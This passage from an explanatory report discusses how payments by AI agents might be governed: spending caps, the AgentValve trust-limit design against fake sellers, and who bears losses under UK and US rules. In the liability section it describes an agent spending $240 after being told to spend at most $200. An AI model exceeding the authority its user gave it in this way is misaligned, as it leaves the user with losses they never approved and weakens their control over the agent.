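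*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests that governments could require caps on the value or number of payments from wallets that agents control, make owners register those wallets, and have unusual payments flagged. It adds that a government could relax these rules if fears about agents turned out to be exaggerated. Registration would be hard to enforce on an open blockchain, where anyone can create a wallet without disclosing that an agent uses it.

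### Limiting what strangers can take

Each owner's spending cap protects only that owner, so a dishonest seller can still take a little from everyone. Reputation scores are supposed to prevent this, but they don't set a maximum loss. Suppose buyers will risk up to $10 on any seller with a score above 90. A cheat with one well-reviewed identity can take $10 from each buyer. With 1,000 such identities, the cheat can take $10,000 from any buyer who deals with them all. Fake reviews on the ERC-8004 registries cost a few cents or less, so the identities are cheap to prepare.

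Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, propose replacing the score with limits on how much each participant trusts particular others. If A trusts C for $5 and C trusts B for $10, then A can pay B up to $5 on the strength of C's trust. A smart contract handles each payment as follows:

1. The buyer submits one or more routes of trust that lead to the seller and together cover the price.
2. The contract checks that every link on those routes has enough unused trust. If not, it refuses the payment.
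3. The money goes straight from the buyer to the seller. The contract reserves the same amount of trust on each link, so nobody else can use it in the meantime.
4. The buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, worth the amount of the payment. A bad report destroys the reserved trust. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, the contract frees the trust without adding a link.

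In one example, two honest buyers, A and C, each trust the dishonest seller B for $10. A also trusts C for $5. B has created four fake sellers and declared that it trusts each of them for $1,000.

| Event | Unused trust, A to B | Unused trust, A to C | Unused trust, C to B | Total paid to B's fake sellers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | $10 | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| A pays the first fake seller $8 | $2 | $5 | $10 | $8 |
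| A tries to pay the second $9, and the contract refuses | $2 | $5 | $10 | $8 |
| A pays the second $7, using $5 of trust through C | $0 | $0 | $5 | $15 |
| C pays the third $5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20 |

Every route from an honest buyer to one of the fake sellers must pass through B, and A and C trust B for only $20 in total. B can create another thousand sellers and trust each for a million dollars without raising that $20 limit. C doesn't lose money when A relies on C's trust, but a bad report from A lowers both A's trust in C and C's trust in B.

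In simulations with up to 10,000 fake identities, the most that buyers could lose stayed the same. Two policies based on total positive reviews or total reported sales would have allowed losses 10,000 times as large. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

The limit applies at any one moment, so losses can exceed it over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract frees the trust and the seller can cheat them again. This is a serious weakness for data purchases because a buyer may never learn that a figure was wrong. A seller can also deal honestly for months to build trust and then cheat everyone at once.

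The protection also blocks many payments by honest users. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of at most about $12. Even with long routes allowed, only 50 went through. Another 44 failed because there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller by any route. In an artificial network of 8,192 participants with six links each, every payment went through under the same rules, so the system could work much better in a larger and better-connected market. But to reach that size, it would have to attract participants while refusing half of their payments.

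Allowing longer routes lets more payments go through, but it also lets malicious buyers destroy more trust between honest participants by making false complaints. If a route can have ten links, a buyer who has spent $1 with honest sellers can destroy up to $9 of trust.

AgentValve starts from a few participants called TrustRoots, whom everyone assumes to be honest, so it still needs something like the central authority in Douceur's argument. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to get a link worth the same amount from a TrustRoot. A seller of one-cent data who pays $1 can then have up to 100 purchases awaiting reports at any time, and can earn more trust from satisfied customers. The fee prevents fake sellers from getting this starting trust for free, but honest newcomers also pay it before they have made any sales.

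AgentValve also costs too much for very small payments. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in gas, or 6 to 30 times the median payment of $0.007 in Gordon AI's records. At the gas price that Ling and colleagues sampled on Base, approval would cost about $0.004, which is still more than half of that median payment. The system would make more sense for approving a session's deposit, since even $0.21 is about 1% of a $20 deposit.

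### Who pays for an agent's mistake

When a bad payment gets past these limits, it can be hard to tell who was responsible. According to Hodge, agent registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but most owners don't, and nobody verifies the claims. A human may not have approved the payment either, because the agent signs it and a facilitator submits it without review. In the Grok theft, it wasn't clear who owned the wallet.

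Controls with thresholds set for people also work poorly for agents. A bank that examines transfers above $1,000 would miss 100,000 one-cent payments to the same seller. If it instead examined every account making more than 50 payments a day, it would flag nearly every busy agent. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that fraud checks should consider the user's original instructions to the agent.

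The user's instruction also matters in deciding who bears the loss. Suppose someone tells an agent to spend up to $200 on a ticket and it spends $240. The bank can see the $240 but may not know about the $200 limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes this problem, and a lawyer quoted by Out-Law News made the same point about UK rules, which treat unauthorized payments differently from authorized ones. Liability can't be assigned until someone establishes whether the agent exceeded its authority.

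If banks refunded every such payment, some customers would lie about what they had told their agents. Srivastava and Paul expect this to become the main kind of fraud wherever customers can reverse payments, because there is usually no record of what the customer allowed. If customers always bore the loss, banks and agent developers would have less reason to prevent mistakes. A signed mandate would help settle cases like the $240 ticket.

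In his July 2026 speech *Growth and regulation*, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, explained that the law usually makes people responsible for what their agents do within the authority they were given, and makes the agent responsible for going beyond it (Bailey, 2026). But an AI agent isn't a legal person and can't be held liable. Bailey asked whether that leaves the owner responsible for everything, including payments that are final, and noted that owners might then restrict their agents in ways that hold back innovation. He left the question open and said it was not for the Bank to answer.

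Two weeks earlier, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden had said that relying on a person to oversee every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic," as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. Having a person review a $0.007 payment would cost more than the payment itself, which supports her view, but people could still approve large payments.

In the UK, HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* (2026), which closed on 6 October, asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorized payments need updating for AI agents. *The Mills Review* (2026), written for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says customers should be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority," in the words of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*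 (2026), the FCA published guidance in November telling firms whose agents move money to work out which of their activities need its authorization.

In the United States, customers may have to bear more of the losses from their agents' mistakes under existing law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers owe for unauthorized transactions, but the Consumer Bankers Association, an industry group, warns that the limit may not apply when someone has given their card details to an agent. In December 2026, regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

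Refund rules work best when a bank or payment company stands between buyer and seller. Someone who holds their own private key and pays a stranger through x402 may have no such company to claim against. Even if the law makes the seller liable, the buyer has to identify the seller, and suing over a one-cent payment would cost far more than the payment.
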